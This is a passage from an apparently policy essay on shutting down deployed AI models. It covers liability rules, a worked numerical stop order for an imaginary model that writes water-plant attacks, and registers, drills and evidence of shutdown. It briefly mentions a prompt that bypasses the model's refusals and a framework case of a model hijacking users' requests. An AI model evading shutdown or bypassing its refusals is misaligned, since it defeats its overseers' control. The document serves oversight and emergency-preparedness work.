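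This second approach could seriously harm open models. Thousands of companies and researchers use published weights for harmless work, and developers who had to pay for every misuse might stop publishing them. The approach would also be unfair to a developer whose customer insisted on having no off switch, as many defence ministries do. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by applying the rule only to models with dangerous abilities, and by letting a well-informed customer accept the responsibility in writing. This acceptance should not remove the rights of people outside the contract who might be hurt.

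A third approach would make the holder legally responsible once someone has told it to stop using the copy. Hosting sites already follow a similar rule for copyright notices. The holder can usually stop the copy more cheaply than anyone else, and it will take a warning more seriously if ignoring it could mean paying for the next accident. But a developer might send alarming notices simply to protect itself or to make customers buy a newer model. A hospital also needs time to replace a model it uses to read scans. A notice should therefore shift responsibility only if it describes a specific danger, gives some evidence and allows a reasonable time to act. Notices won't influence a thief, and they can't reach a holder the developer doesn't know about.

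These approaches work best together. The developer should be responsible for its security and for the decision to deliver the weights, since it controls both before anyone else is involved. The holder should be responsible for what happens after it receives a proper safety notice. In an emergency, whoever controls the copy should have to act, and the law should define control as the practical ability to stop the copy, including through a partner that has agreed to follow the developer's instructions. This definition would make both the developer and AWS responsible for stopping a copy on Bedrock.

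Lawmakers should also stop penalising developers for keeping an off switch. In American courts, if a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove the shop was negligent, partly because shops might otherwise delay repairs. A statute could similarly provide that having a shutdown mechanism does not by itself extend a developer's liability. The developer would still be liable for carelessly failing to use the mechanism when it knew about a serious danger.

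Even if the law divides responsibility sensibly, victims may go without compensation when the damage costs more than the responsible company can pay. The United States requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. A similar requirement for developers of the most dangerous models would also help victims of a stolen copy, because they could be paid even if no one finds the thief.

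## A stop order worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer finds that its model can write working attacks on the control systems of water treatment plants, and that one simple prompt gets past the model's refusals. Copies are running in all six places covered in earlier sections, and the developer decides to stop them all. The developer, the model and the numbers are imaginary, but some of the numbers can be checked against the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

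### Deciding to stop

Someone first has to decide that the discovery is serious enough to justify the order. *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 framework by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, recommends that developers write down in advance what evidence would trigger each response. In one of its examples, proof that somebody is using a model to design a new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting and a decision to move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. The industry has not agreed on such triggers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a model acting outside human control should set off an emergency response.

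The plan also has to specify who can give the order. In another of the framework's invented cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there was a hack but does not know the cause. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without them. The team finds out only afterwards that the model was responsible.

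The framework also describes the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause the line. Letting more people stop a model makes a slow response less likely but a mistaken stop more likely. A mistake is easiest to reverse on the developer's own service, so the night team could have full authority to stop the model there but need a second person's approval before contacting partners and customers.

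Some failures happen too fast for this process. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. The framework therefore suggests that some restrictions should trigger automatically. In the water case, a filter could block the known prompt on the developer's own service while people decided what to do about the other copies.

### The first 30 days

The calculation below measures running capacity, the number of requests all the copies together could answer in an hour. Total capacity before the order is 100 points.

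| Place | Points | What happens after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 50 | It is off within an hour |
| Cloud partners | 30 | They all comply at 24 hours |
| On-premises, connected | 8 | Each copy checks in once a day and stops when it receives the order |
| On-premises, cut off when the order is given | 2 | Each copy stops when its 7-day lease runs out |
| Air-gapped government network | 4 | The government keeps its copies running |
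| Devices | 5 | 90% reconnect, after five days on average |
| Leaked copies | 1 | They keep running |

The connected on-premises copies check in at times spread evenly over the day. After one hour, 1/24 of them have received the order, so 8 × 23/24 = 7.67 points are still running. The cut-off copies stop between six and seven days after the order, as in the earlier table of leases.

For devices, the formula used earlier for phones gives the points still running after *t* days as

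5 × (1 − 0.9(1 − e^(−t/5))).

| Points still running | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud partners | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-premises, connected | 7.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-premises, cut off | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Devices | 4.96 | 4.18 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Leaked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **49.6** | **11.2** | **6.6** | **5.5** |

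The developer stops almost 89 points in the first day and fewer than six in the following 29.

The suspension of Fable 5 offers a rough check on the first two assumptions. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and AWS's notice followed 36 minutes later. Companies may post a notice before or after they switch a model off, so these times are only a rough guide to when each company did so.

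They suggest that 24 hours is slow for a partner that wants to help. If the imaginary partners needed only four hours, 18.5 points would still be running after four hours instead of 48.5. One hour for the developer's own service looks optimistic unless the company has already settled who decides and what the lawyers need to see. If its own service took as long as Anthropic's notice did, 99.6 points would still be running after the first hour.

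### Changing one assumption at a time

The last column of the next table adds up point-days, because a total on a given day does not show how much the model ran before then. One point-day is one point of capacity running for one day. Without a stop order, the 30 days would total 3,000 point-days. The column assumes that the developer's own service runs at full capacity for its last hour.

| Case | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days | Point-days over 30 days |
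|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 11.2 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 237 |
| A partner holding 10 points refuses | 21.2 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 527 |
| The cut-off copies have 30-day leases | 11.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 283 |
| The government agrees, and stops at 24 hours | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 121 |

The partner's refusal has the largest effect, nearly tripling the capacity left after a month and more than doubling the point-days. The real effect could be larger, because customers who lost the model elsewhere might move to the partner that still sold it, and the partner could add machines to serve them.

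A developer can also do more about this risk than about most of the others if it acts before delivery. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to require any partner that holds the weights to comply with the developer's decisions to restrict or stop a model. Some cloud terms already cover withdrawal. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum includes consent and revocation procedures for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

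The government's decision comes second. Its four points account for 120 of the original 237 point-days because they never stop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that if nobody can safely shut down a deployment any longer, that ability must be restored before the model takes any more safety-relevant actions. A classified network could meet this rule without giving the developer any access if the government's administrators had a tested way to stop the model, though they might still choose not to use it, as in this case.

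The longer leases don't change the total after 30 days, because the last of them has just run out, but they add 46 point-days. A developer that looked only at that total would miss the three extra weeks those copies ran.

The assumption about devices matters less, unless the model comes with the operating system. If the replacement spread as slowly as iOS 18 did, 8.7 points would still be running after a month instead of 5.5.

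### When one copy can become many

For some dangers, such as bad medical advice, cutting the model's capacity by 94% would probably prevent most of the harm. But an attacker who wants to break into one water plant needs only one working copy, so the same cut might not protect the plant at all. For that kind of danger, the developer should care more about who still has the weights than about how many requests they can serve.

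A remaining copy can also multiply. Suppose the people running the leaked model double its capacity every week. After 30 days, that capacity would have grown from 1 point to 19.5, and the total would be 24.0 points instead of 5.5. The leak would then matter more than the partner's refusal. Weekly doubling is fast for a large model because someone has to find and pay for the chips, though copying the file takes only hours.

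The figure for leaked copies is also the least reliable in the calculation. A developer can measure its own service and estimate its partners' capacity from their bills, but nobody reports how much of a leaked model is running. If the true figure were 3 points instead of 1, the developer could not tell, and its claim to have 5.5 points left would be wrong by more than a third.

### The register and the contacts

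To send the order, the developer needs to know where the copies are. *Deployment Corrections* advises keeping records of who has access to a model and by what means, whether any other party has the full model, and where it runs. A hospital's entry in such a register might contain:

- the version of the weights and their hash,
- the servers that run them and the location of any backups,
- the date the lease runs out and the time of the last check-in,
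- any fine-tuned versions the hospital has made, and
- a phone number that someone with the power to stop the model will answer at night.

The register entry for a derivative should name its parent model, or an order to stop the parent may miss the derivative. The hospital will have to report its own fine-tuned versions and backups, so the register will have gaps if customers don't report carefully. A thief could also use the register to find out who holds the model, so the developer should protect it.

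The developer should also know whom to call at companies that rent out computing power, even if they hold no copy of the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that these companies can suspend the hardware a model would need to spread by itself. They could also close the account of someone running a leaked copy.

The framework divides customers into individual, commercial and safety-critical users, and advises telling safety-critical users first. They also need a fallback agreed beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. In the water case, an earlier model is a good fallback only if the developer has checked that the same prompt doesn't work on it. The framework also warns that guarantees of minimum service could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, and suggests exceptions for emergencies.

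Companies that build the model into their own products also need the warning. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records that Notion, which makes note-taking software, announced at 11:04 p.m. on the night of the suspension that it had disabled Fable 5 and that customers' custom agents would use Claude Opus 4.8. GitLab's users got errors instead. A developer that keeps a list of these products, with an engineer's name for each, can warn the companies before their users find out.

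### Rehearsals

A phone number in the register may be two years out of date, and the developer will learn this during the emergency unless it has tried the number before. The criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, include at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months. They also include a written plan with trigger thresholds, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week.

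No leading developer appears to have published the results of a drill in which it tried to stop a model everywhere. The Fable 5 suspension is the nearest public equivalent, though it was unplanned and did not involve copies on customers' own servers or on devices. Guidance is also at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists response playbooks for AI incidents as work to be done and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness. It suggests that the playbooks give different instructions to developers, the organisations that run their models and the targets of attacks.

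Developers could use the model retirements they already carry out as practice for a stop order, with little extra work. When an old model reaches its final date, the developer could ask every partner to remove it at a particular hour, time how long each one takes, and check every Region afterwards. An unannounced call on a Sunday night would better test whether contacts can be reached, and need not involve stopping anything. For a classified network, the government may accept only a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an imaginary emergency.

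An exercise should include a stage in which the order fails. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions RAND ran about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second stage, the organisers introduced an equally capable, openly published model with few safeguards. The participants then lost their leverage over the first model's developer. The water company's defenders would face the same problem if another model could write the same attacks, even after every copy of the first had stopped.

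*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that developers, computing companies and government agencies hold regular tabletop exercises together. It also recommends reviews that do not blame individuals, because people then give more honest accounts of what went wrong. An engineer who forgot to list a test server is more likely to mention it if they won't lose their job for doing so.

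### Evidence that each copy has stopped

The developer should decide before the emergency what it will accept as evidence from each holder.

| Place | Evidence of a stop | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Own service | Server logs and a failed test request | A forgotten test server |
| Cloud partner | Failed test requests in every Region and a signed statement | Private arrangements and internal copies |
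| On-premises, connected | An acknowledgement sent at check-in | A second copy running in other software |
| On-premises, cut off | The lease's end date, followed by a certificate or an inspection | A holder who removed the lease |
| Government network | A written statement from a named officer | Anything the officer does not know or may not disclose |
| Devices | Reports from devices that have deleted or disabled the model | Offline devices and files that users copied |
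| Leaked copies | A public website that no longer offers the model | Every private copy |

In the original case, the developer could have direct evidence after a week that 91.4 of the 100 points had stopped: 50 on its own service, 30 at its partners, 8 on connected servers and 3.4 on devices. Another 2 points should have stopped because their leases ran out, but the developer has heard nothing from those machines since before the order. The remaining 6.6 are still running. In its report to the authorities, the developer should list the 2 points separately until someone has contacted the holders.
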